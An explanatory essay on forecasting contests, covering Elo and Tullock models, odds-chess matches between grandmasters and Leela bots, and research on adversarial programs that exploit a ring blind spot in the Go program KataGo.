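Here *x* is one side's strength or spending, *y* is the other side's, *p* is the first side's chance of winning, and *m* is the decisiveness. Suppose the first side is four times as strong.

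| Decisiveness *m* | Calculation | Stronger side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 / (2 + 1) | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 / (4 + 1) | 0.80 |
| 3 | 64 / (64 + 1) | 0.98 |

A raffle has a decisiveness *m* of 1, because someone who holds four of the five tickets wins four times in five. If *m* is 0, strength makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If *m* is very large, even a slightly stronger side almost always wins.

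Tullock's formula turns into Elo's if we define a player's strength as 10^(rating/400) and set *m* to 1. Chess can still be less random than a raffle, because Elo ratings come from the results themselves, whereas Tullock's *x* and *y* are things we can measure before the contest, such as money or soldiers. In a more decisive game, the better players win more often, so their ratings move further apart. The ratings therefore already reflect how decisive the game is, and a 200-point gap means an expected score of about 0.76 in any game where the formula fits.

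Luck matters more in ludo, a race game with dice. Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, rated 320,978 people who had played 4.6 million two-player games online. A model based on the rating gap picked the winner 52 percent of the time when the players were within 30 points of each other, and 75 percent of the time when they were 200 to 500 points apart. Only five games had a gap above 500 points. The ludo ratings ranged from 776 to 1452, whereas those of human chess players range from 1400 to above 2800. The ludo range is narrower partly because the ratings had only two and a half months to spread out.

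The gaps between the ludo ratings were also larger than the results justified. To fit the games between people, the 400 in Elo's formula would have to be about 500. For 184,000 simulated games between seven computer programs, it would be about 411, very close to the standard 400. The programs stick to one strategy and never improve, so the closer fit suggests that the formula works best when the players' strength doesn't change.

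Upsets are common in team sports. In *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, Eli Ben-Naim, Federico Vazquez and Sidney Redner (2006) examined about 300,000 games from five leagues, some of them going back more than a century. The team with the worse record going into the game won about 45 percent of the time in top-level English football, 44 percent in American baseball, 41 percent in ice hockey, and between 36 and 37 percent in both basketball and American football.

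These figures depend on how evenly matched a league's teams are as well as on how much luck affects its games, and American leagues use drafts and salary rules to keep teams close in strength. A team's record is also a poor measure of its strength after only a few games. The 45 percent in football therefore doesn't mean that a vastly better team would lose almost half its matches.

Luck matters less when a contest consists of many small parts. One or two goals often decide a football match, while a basketball game has dozens of baskets, so a lucky one rarely decides the result. Likewise, a team that wins 60 percent of its games against an opponent will win a best-of-seven series 71 percent of the time. A chess game of forty moves favours the stronger player for the same reason.

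### One chance in 1.3 million

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated his own chess rating at about 1100 and calculated his chances against Stockfish 14, which he rated at 3549. Under the Elo formula, that 2,449-point gap gives him an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million. He called such estimates "somewhat crude" for very large differences, and this one is doubtful for several reasons.

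No one has tested the formula on a gap near this size. We would need to see about 4 million games in a row without an event to show with 95 percent confidence that its chance is below 1 in 1.3 million. The result also depends heavily on the rating scale. If the true gap is five-sixths of the rated one, as in Sonas's 2011 data, the chance becomes about 1 in 127,000. If we shrink only the part between 1100 and 2000, to his later figure of 60 percent, it becomes about 1 in 167,000. In addition, titotal had converted his rating from an online one with a calculator he found on the web, and a 100-point error in the converted rating would change the result by a factor of almost two.

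titotal guessed that his real chance was much lower than the formula suggests, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish. That is a different kind of chance. The Elo formula describes how often weaker players beat stronger ones at chess, and it has no term for broken software.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how to allow for this. When a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be far larger than the probability itself. We should therefore add up both possibilities:

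P(win) = P(win if the model is right) × P(model is right) + P(win if the model is wrong) × P(model is wrong)

The numbers in the first two columns below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the correction works.

| Assumed chance that the model is wrong | Assumed chance of winning if it is wrong | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (not needed) | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93,000 |
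| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the second row, 93 percent of the amateur's chance comes from cases where the model is wrong, such as when the program crashes or someone has left it on a beginner's setting. A stronger engine would barely change the total, because the overall chance would still be 1 in 100,000 even if the amateur had no chance in a normal game.

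In this correction, the assumed chance of winning if the model is wrong needs as much thought as the assumed chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a lottery ticket has a calculated 1 in 10 million chance of winning. The organizers may have miscalculated the odds, but most mistakes they could make wouldn't help this particular ticket. So even if we assume a 1 percent chance of error everywhere, some outcomes are still very unlikely.

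The correction matters little for an ordinary bet on the game, because Stockfish is an overwhelming favourite in every row of the table. It matters when somebody relies on exactly how small Stockfish's chance of losing is, for example by risking a million dollars to win one dollar if Stockfish doesn't lose. That bet is slightly good if the true chance is 1 in 1.3 million, but terrible if it is 1 in 93,000.

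### Humans against engines on equal terms

Matches without a handicap between humans and engines support the forecast, but they are few and mostly old. For several years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the best humans competed about evenly with engines. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002. Kasparov drew matches with two other programs in 2003.

Top players then stopped beating the best programs. In 2005 the program Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the ten best players in the world, by 5.5–0.5. In November of that year Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz in Bilbao, in what chess writers usually call the last human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, by 4–2. Across the Adams and Kramnik matches, the humans drew five of the 12 games and lost the other seven.

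Twelve games can't establish a probability of 1 in 100, let alone 1 in a million, and since 2006 interest has shifted to games in which the engine has a handicap. Our confidence about Stockfish 17 therefore rests partly on indirect evidence. It is far stronger than engines that are far stronger than those of 2006, which already beat the world champion. This reasoning usually holds in chess, but players who found weaknesses in top Go programs have shown that it can fail elsewhere.

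### Not knowing who is stronger

The worst outcome forecasts come from people who are wrong about which side is stronger. Sonas had good data on past games, but in October 2003 he wrote that the battle between humans and chess computers looked dead even despite huge advances in technology, and he didn't think it inevitable that computers would surpass the top humans. The chess computer Hydra beat Adams less than two years later.

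The same thing happened in Go on a larger scale. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it might take another ten years for a computer to beat a top professional without a handicap. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Fan was a professional but much weaker than the world's best players, and experts who studied the games thought the same of AlphaGo. Lee Sedol said he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1 in their match in March 2016, but he lost 4–1.

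Lee's forecast was reasonable if AlphaGo was still as strong as it had been in October. Silver and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, rated the version that beat Fan at about 3,140, on a scale where Lee's rating was roughly 3,500. By the Elo formula, that version would have won about one game in ten against him. But DeepMind had kept training the program for five months, and the games against Fan couldn't show how much it had improved.

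A human champion's strength rarely changes much in five months, so a rating that old is usually good enough. When a program is improving quickly, a forecaster may be sure that the gap is large but unsure which side is ahead. Suppose a forecaster had thought AlphaGo was equally likely to be 400 points stronger or 400 points weaker than Lee. AlphaGo's expected score in the first game would have been 0.5, the same as if the players were equal, even though the forecaster expected a one-sided match. After AlphaGo won that game, the forecaster's probability that it was the stronger player would have risen to 91 percent.

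## How large a handicap offsets superior skill

Knowing which side is stronger is enough to forecast a chess game played on equal terms, but not one where the stronger side starts with a handicap. Stockfish can't win with only its king, but it will still beat nearly everybody if it starts one pawn down. A handicap somewhere between these two would give both sides equal chances. Its size depends on the opponent, how much time the players have, and the kind of engine.

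### An amateur against Stockfish without its queen

The blogger titotal, whose rating of about 1100 gave him one chance in 1.3 million in an even game, looked for a handicap that would offset this gap by playing Stockfish 14 on Lichess with some of its pieces removed. He used the site's highest level, which gives the engine one second per move. At queen odds he won his first three games and lost only one of ten. At two-bishop odds he won two games and lost two. At rook odds he lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and he needed about 30 more to win. He played a few games at knight odds and lost them all badly.

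The last column of this table uses the Elo formula to estimate how well Stockfish was playing, judging only by its results against titotal.

| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's score | Stockfish's estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| its queen | 10 | about 90% | about 700 |
| two bishops | 4 | 50% | about 1100 |
| a rook | about 50 | about 3% | about 1700 |

titotal estimated Stockfish's rating in an even game at 3549, so playing without its queen lowered its rating by roughly 2,800 points. The figure for the two-bishop handicap is close to a guess, because someone who wins only a quarter of games with that handicap in the long run would still win at least two out of four about a quarter of the time.

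At queen odds, he tried to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. In the usual scoring, a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. He began with 39 points against 30, which is 30 percent more. If both sides trade off all their knights and bishops, he has 27 against 18, which is 50 percent more. If the rooks go too, he has 17 against 8, more than twice as much. Trading also leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

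On this scoring, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, so it's odd that rook odds were so much harder for titotal. He explains that a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. In the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time he could use his extra rook, he had usually lost most of his advantage. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman thinks the usual values apply to endgames. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he estimates that in the starting position a knight is worth 3 pawns, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. Two bishops are then worth about 7 and a rook only 4, which fits titotal's results much better.

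### Handicaps are worth less between weak players

As a child, titotal sometimes lost to his father even when his father started without a queen, although his father was far weaker than Stockfish. This handicap only helps a player who can avoid losing their own queen.

He quotes Kaufman on how quickly a knight's value falls as the players get weaker. It is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is about the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. When Kaufman, rated about 2400, gave knight odds to his students, he broke even with those rated around 1800, so the knight was worth 600 points. Kaufman guesses that an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400, and an 1100 player to a 900. He thinks a knight is worth perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds.

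Starting a knight ahead matters less in a game between weak players, because each side may lose two or three pieces by accident. In a game between masters, the knight may be the only material advantage either side ever has. We therefore can't assign a missing piece a single Elo value and subtract it from an engine's rating.

### How to build an engine for odds games

Stockfish did badly without its queen partly because nobody had designed it for such games. An ordinary engine assumes its opponent will reply strongly. When it is a queen down, every move loses against strong replies, so it has little basis for preferring moves that a human would find difficult.

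Suppose the engine has two moves. The quiet one leads to a slow loss, and the human will later make a losing mistake only 5 percent of the time. The other sets a trap. One reply refutes it and wins immediately for the human, but any other reply loses the human's extra queen. An engine that assumes perfect replies plays the quiet move. If real opponents miss the refutation 40 percent of the time, the trap is a much better choice.

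Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that play with the ordinary networks got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. The network seemed to evaluate positions with missing bishops as if the bishops were still on the board.

Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps. One of them, Kolby Mcgowan, described the method in the thread where Kaufman gave his piece values. A Leela network plays with a piece missing against a second network that imitates humans, and the two never swap colours. A new network trained on these games learns to play one colour with the handicap and the other as a human would. The volunteers needed 100,000 to 500,000 games when they started from a strong existing network. Kaufman estimates that starting from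 scratch would take millions.

### When more search makes odds play worse

Even with these networks, letting the engine search longer eventually made it play worse. Leela chooses a move by exploring possible continuations thousands of times, increasingly focusing on the moves that turn out well for the side making them. A longer search therefore finds better replies for the simulated opponent, which soon plays much better than the human at the board. Leela then stops rating the traps as worthwhile and goes back to playing like an ordinary engine.

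Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixes this by limiting how much the imaginary opponent can improve. The search works normally until it has visited a position where the opponent is to move a set number of times, *N*. It then freezes the opponent's choices there:

P(opponent plays a move) = visits to that move at the freeze / *N*

For example, suppose that *N* is 10 and the search has tried a natural-looking capture seven times and a quiet defence three times. From then on, the imaginary opponent captures 70 percent of the time, even if thousands of further visits show that the capture loses. Leela keeps improving its own moves as the search continues.

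Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against the same opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search won fewer games with 20,000 positions than with 800. Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games, so the percentages are hard to judge. But the Leela developers had already limited the search for this reason, to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Joshi reports that search-contempt gained about 150 Elo points against humans online.

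The problem is only partly solved. Mcgowan says a long search still eventually refutes its own tricks. A low limit can also lead Leela into real blunders because the search models its opponent as too weak, so the current version mixes the two kinds of search.

The odds engines also avoid even trades, because these help the side with more material, which is why titotal looked for them. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. He disagreed with a commenter who thought the bots' style would work only on humans. In the developers' tests, the bots did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He thinks they also have an advantage against traditional engines, though probably a smaller one.

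### Matches against grandmasters

Kaufman, who reports most of these results, isn't a neutral observer, because he runs the bots on his home computers, tunes their settings, updates their opening moves and chooses their networks. However, he reports defeats as well as victories, and many of the games are public on Lichess, so others can check the scores. His estimates of the rating a human needs for an even match depend more on his own judgement.

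An independent report in the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress, *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, covers three of the matches in the table below, those against David Navara, Awonder Liang and Joel Benjamin. Time limits give the minutes for the whole game plus the seconds added for each move, so 3+2 means three minutes plus two seconds per move.

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time limit | Leela's score – human's score |
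|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, 2024 | a knight | rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | a knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Liang | a knight | rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Benjamin, 2025 | a knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | a knight | blitz | 14–2 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | a rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |

Navara played Leela before it had a network for knight odds, and the others played it afterwards. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) compares the Lenderman result, from an unofficial match, with the best previous attempt at a similar speed, in which the engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches against grandmasters.

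Benjamin was 60 years old and rated 2473 when he won his match. VnExpress reports that he won the first two games by getting closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long been difficult for engines. Leela won the fifth game after he miscalculated. He then protected his lead by repeating moves for a draw in two games where he was ahead in material. A post in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes the last game as a "miracle draw" for Leela from a losing endgame.

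Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz. After Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds, Kaufman wrote in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that rook odds were appropriate for him at 3+2. Nakamura lost again at rook odds, which surprised him because he had expected the larger handicap to help more. By the Elo formula, Leela played about 340 points better than he did at knight odds and 130 points better at rook odds. The larger handicap was therefore worth only about 200 points to him, although he had White in eight of the 14 games at rook odds. Kaufman had also moved the bot to a faster graphics card between the matches, but he thought this made little difference.

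### The Jerusalem tournament

The largest test in classical chess took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players at the Jerusalem Club each played two games against Leela. They had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the organizers paid prize money for wins and draws so that players would take the games seriously, and playing at the club ruled out cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once.

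Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds. Leela won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, the rating at which a player would be expected to get that score against them. Players at that level can qualify for the title of FIDE master, one step below international master.

A performance rating based on 31 games is fairly imprecise. If the games were independent, its 95 percent range would be roughly 2220 to 2460. The human players may also have been better than their ratings, since 12 of the 17 who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings do.

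Leela did better against stronger opponents. In 17 games against titled players, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3, for a performance rating of 2417. Leela Chess Zero explains that the engine plays as if its opponent could score 50 percent at these odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

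The humans had to play extremely well to win. Lichess gives each player an accuracy percentage by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, and everyone who won at rook odds scored at least 97 percent. Some players reached 90 to 92 percent and still lost. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until the human made a serious mistake that brought the game close, and then won as the human made further small errors.

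The other seven games had different handicaps. Leela won both games at knight odds, including one against the event's highest-rated player, an international master. At two-knight odds it won one game, lost one and drew three, one of them because a computer crashed.

### Queen for knight

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating over 2500 who could win a match of 30 consecutive blitz games against a Leela bot giving "queen for knight", meaning that Leela starts without its queen and the human starts without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that at three minutes per game, with no extra time, Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

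Two grandmasters and nine international masters still scored far below even. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, finally won the prize by scoring 20–14, although he lost more games than he won on his first day. The next-best player scored 25–32. At the slower speed, Leela's performance rating was 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average. On 21 March, Kaufman opened another challenge at two-knight odds. He expected the winner would probably again have to be one of the very best blitz players.

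The programmer Christopher Whittington objected that such fast games prove little, because people make silly mistakes when short of time. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that titled players won't play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He agreed that the bot's performance would be several hundred points lower in long games, and thought a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as a 2200 player at 30+10.

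Another commenter in the thread noted that the human should win from this starting position with good play, so Leela can win or draw only if the human makes a mistake. The results are still meaningful because humans do make mistakes, and forecasting one of these games requires estimating how often.

### Fast games and slow games

In blitz games at rook odds against players from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. In classical games at the same odds in Jerusalem, the same bot's performance rating was 2321. The difference of nearly 600 points is somewhat larger than the 500 that the Leela Chess Zero project gives as the usual estimate for the gap between blitz and classical chess in human play.

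But the blitz players had an average rating of 2714, more than 500 points above the players in Jerusalem. Since the bots tend to perform better against stronger opponents, some of the difference in their performance may be due to the opponents' strength rather than to time.

Liang's match avoids this problem because he played at both speeds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives his results as no wins, four draws and six losses in blitz (3+2), and one win, seven draws and six losses overall. He therefore scored 2 points out of 10 in blitz and 2.5 out of 4 in the slower games, with one win and three draws. Four games are too few to measure the effect, but he did better in the slower games, as expected.

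Longer time limits help the human more because Leela plays in seconds whatever the limit, while a human with more time can check each move for traps. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical chess a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Either halving the time to 45 minutes or shuffling the pieces in the starting position would raise each figure by about 100 points. These estimates imply that hundreds of players could beat Leela at knight odds with enough time, whereas in blitz even Nakamura scored only 2 out of 16.

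### Testing a forecast about AlphaZero

The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used odds chess to argue that even a superhuman player can't overcome a large enough disadvantage. It estimated the rating of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, at about 3500 and valued a pawn at about 200 points. It concluded that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen and that a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it. The Elo formula gives the grandmaster an expected score of 0.997.

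The forecast has failed badly for odds engines in blitz. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a human needs to be close to international master level, roughly 2400 rather than 1500, to break even at queen odds. In July 2025 Leela beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, rated 2532, by 3–1 in three-minute games. Kaufman, quoted in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025), reports that Ehlvest moved faster than he needed to and thought this was the main reason he lost. Four hurried games wouldn't prove much by themselves, but if Leela played at 1500, Ehlvest would be expected to drop about one point in 400 games, and he dropped three in the four he played.

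The forecast looks much more accurate for ordinary engines. AlphaZero uses a kind of search that gets worse at queen odds when it runs too long. Joshi says that before 2023 even the best engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds. Stockfish played at only about 700 against titotal, so 1500 may even have been too high. The essay wrongly treated the disadvantage of a missing queen as fixed, when programmers could reduce it a great deal without making the engine any better at normal chess.

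The forecast may also be roughly right for slow games. Kaufman, who is 78, says he generally loses to the queen-odds bot in blitz but wins when he has more time. Leela Chess Zero's estimates for classical chess don't include queen odds. If the bot's rating drops by about 600 points in classical chess, as it seems to at rook odds, it would play at about 1800, and a grandmaster rated 2500 would have an expected score of 0.98 against it.

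## Strong players with exploitable weaknesses

Both players know about a handicap before the game starts, so a forecaster can allow for it. A strong player can also have a weakness that nobody has noticed, and an opponent who finds it may win nearly every game without a handicap. This happened to the best Go programs in 2022.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating measures a player's average performance against the opponents it actually meets. It is much less useful for predicting how the player would do against someone who has found the situations it handles worst. An exploitable weakness is a kind of situation in which a player that is strong on average plays badly, so an opponent who can create that situation wins repeatedly.

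Such a weakness can have almost no effect on a rating. Suppose a program scores 99 percent against ordinary opponents, but one opponent in 10,000 knows a trick that beats it 97 percent of the time. The program's average score falls from 99 percent to 98.99 percent, which lowers its rating by about two points. The rating still gives a good forecast for most opponents, but it predicts the wrong winner when the opponent knows the trick.

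Game theorists measure a player's worst-case strength by its exploitability, which is how much more the opponent best suited to beating that player could gain than if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can calculate this for a game as large as Go, but an opponent that beats the player shows a minimum value for its exploitability.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

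Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They estimated KataGo's rating at about 4500 when it searched 512 positions per move, compared with 3845 for the best human at the time.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacking program learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, as follows.

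1. The attacker started with a random network, so it knew nothing about Go.
2. It played first against early, weak versions of KataGo, which the developers had published, and moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough.
3. When planning a move, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues allowed it to run this network on any position, but not to look at the numbers inside it.
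4. It learned only from its own moves, because its job was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.

The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

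They trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 percent of the total for KataGo. These are its results against KataGo with the patch switched off.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
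| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could be between about 58 and 84 percent. But KataGo still lost most of those games while searching 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones. The attacker first places a small group that looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring, which the attacker then slowly surrounds from outside. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, this took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have saved its stones at any time until move 189. The expert thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent until just before it lost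 the ring, often until one move before.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge whether a ring of stones is safe. Rings are very rare in normal games, so a program that trains by playing against itself hardly ever encounters one. Searching further ahead helps but does not fix the problem. Wang and colleagues took five positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win and let it search a billion positions from each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

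### A human repeats the win

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap himself. According to the Financial Times, he ranked one level below the top amateur grade. Without computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. The program was a version of KataGo that someone else had set up, so he had no access to its network.

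Pelrine also won while giving KataGo handicaps of three, five and finally nine stones. A professional who received nine stones would beat practically anyone, human or machine. In the odds games against Leela, the weaker player needed extra material to have a chance, but Pelrine won while giving up an advantage, even though he was much weaker than KataGo at ordinary Go.

The trap also works on other programs. Pelrine beat the Go program Leela Zero while it was searching 100,000 positions per move, and other people have used the trap against several more programs. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. Those scores are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program.

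These results started an argument about the word "superhuman". Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman because it plays ordinary Go far better than any person. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws the opposite conclusion from the same games, because strong humans can beat the programs. A forecaster doesn't have to take sides, because neither label predicts the result against every opponent. KataGo is a huge favourite against a professional who has never heard of the trap and a clear underdog against Pelrine.

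### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with a ring as the starting point for 0.08 percent of its practice games. By the following May, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the new version searching 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days. It won 47 percent of 400 games against the new version searching 4,096 positions per move, still using rings but in a slightly different way.

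Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the attacker can only make legal moves, the program is already far better than humans, and beginners quickly learn to avoid the trap.

The simplest defence extended the training that KataGo's developers had begun, in which the program practised from positions prepared by hand. Another defence took nine rounds. In each round, a copy of KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved copy. For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the weakness. None of these defences held against newly trained attackers.

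| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against an attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent comes from an attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The attacks in the other rows all use some kind of ring. To a human the variants look much the same and are about equally easy to avoid, but a program that has learned to handle one can still fail against another. Pelrine repeated several of them by hand.

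The defences did help, since an attacker that needs KataGo to play quickly is less of a threat than the original attacker was. The attacker that won 81 percent of its games in the table won only 4 percent when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, where several of the researchers work, reports a similar result for the December 2023 version of KataGo. A ring attack beat that version 65 percent of the time at 4,096 positions per move, but only 27 percent at 65,536.

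Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, but this depends on which amounts of computing we compare. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, which favours the defender. But a defender who fixes every known trick may still lose to the next one. The final attacker had used only 26 percent as much computing as the program it was beating, and the outside attacker less than 5 percent.

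More recent work tries to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches directly for many different situations that a program handles badly, without training an attacker first. Such searches could help attackers or defenders. Tseng and colleagues wanted them for defence, because a developer who can produce many attacks quickly can train a program against all of them.

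### Cycles that a rating cannot represent

The attacker that beats KataGo plays Go badly. A member of Wang's team who was new to the game beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS and ended up at about 17 kyu, a novice rank. These games were slightly unfair to the attacker because it planned its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, but the team doubted that a better model of humans would have made much difference.

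The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a novice, and the novice beats the attacker, so the results form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

No set of ratings can fit these results. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3 percent puts the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. KataGo is thousands of points above a novice, so the attacker should be even further above the novice, but it loses to novices. Ratings rank players in a single order, so they can't represent a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker.

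A rating system assigns ratings even when players beat each other in a cycle. Suppose that A beats B in 90 percent of games, B beats C in 90 percent and C beats A in 90 percent, and that each pair plays equally often. All three players score 50 percent overall, so they get the same rating. The system then forecasts an even game for every pair, although one player in each pair wins 90 percent of the time.

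Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength through a chain of matches between programs, starting from one that had beaten four leading professionals 20–0. This method assumes that players can be ranked on a single scale. There is little reason to doubt the estimate, since all the programs in the chain were trying to play good Go, but their own attacker shows that such a chain can fail.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) separate transitive strength, which lets a better player beat all worse ones, from cyclic differences, where one style beats another without being better in general. They suggest that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle, where there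 are many styles with different strengths and weaknesses. It narrows again near perfect play because few strategies are that good and they leave little to exploit.

They prove part of this. If each player can send the other *n* bits of information through moves before the result is settled, then for any pattern of wins and losses among 2^*n* strategies (rounded down to a whole number), the game contains a set of strategies with that pattern. The players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, and then one of them loses on purpose if the pattern requires it. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which is enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

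No sensible person would play most of these strategies, so the proof shows only that huge cycles exist among weak players. The claim that cycles fade among the strongest players is a hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues tested it on nine games and found the spinning-top shape in all of them.

The attack on KataGo may be consistent with the spinning top model, although Wang and colleagues present it as evidence against the expectation that KataGo should have been safe. The top represents perfect play, and nobody knows how far KataGo is from that. KataGo could be far better than every human and still not be near the top, if humans are a long way down. The attack is harder to reconcile with a simplified version of the model, in which players belong to layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. Any cycle must then fit inside a single layer, so KataGo would have to share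 a layer with a novice.

Czarnecki and colleagues also warned that cycles can affect trained programs much more than human players. They noted that people had already found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

### A fortress that Stockfish misjudges

Stockfish has blind spots too. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a chess position, known as a fortress, in which White has extra pieces but can't break through. Black doesn't have to capture anything and can move the king back and forth. The game will end in a draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A beginner can see this, but Stockfish and Leela both misjudge the position. Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White until its search gets close enough to the fifty-move limit.

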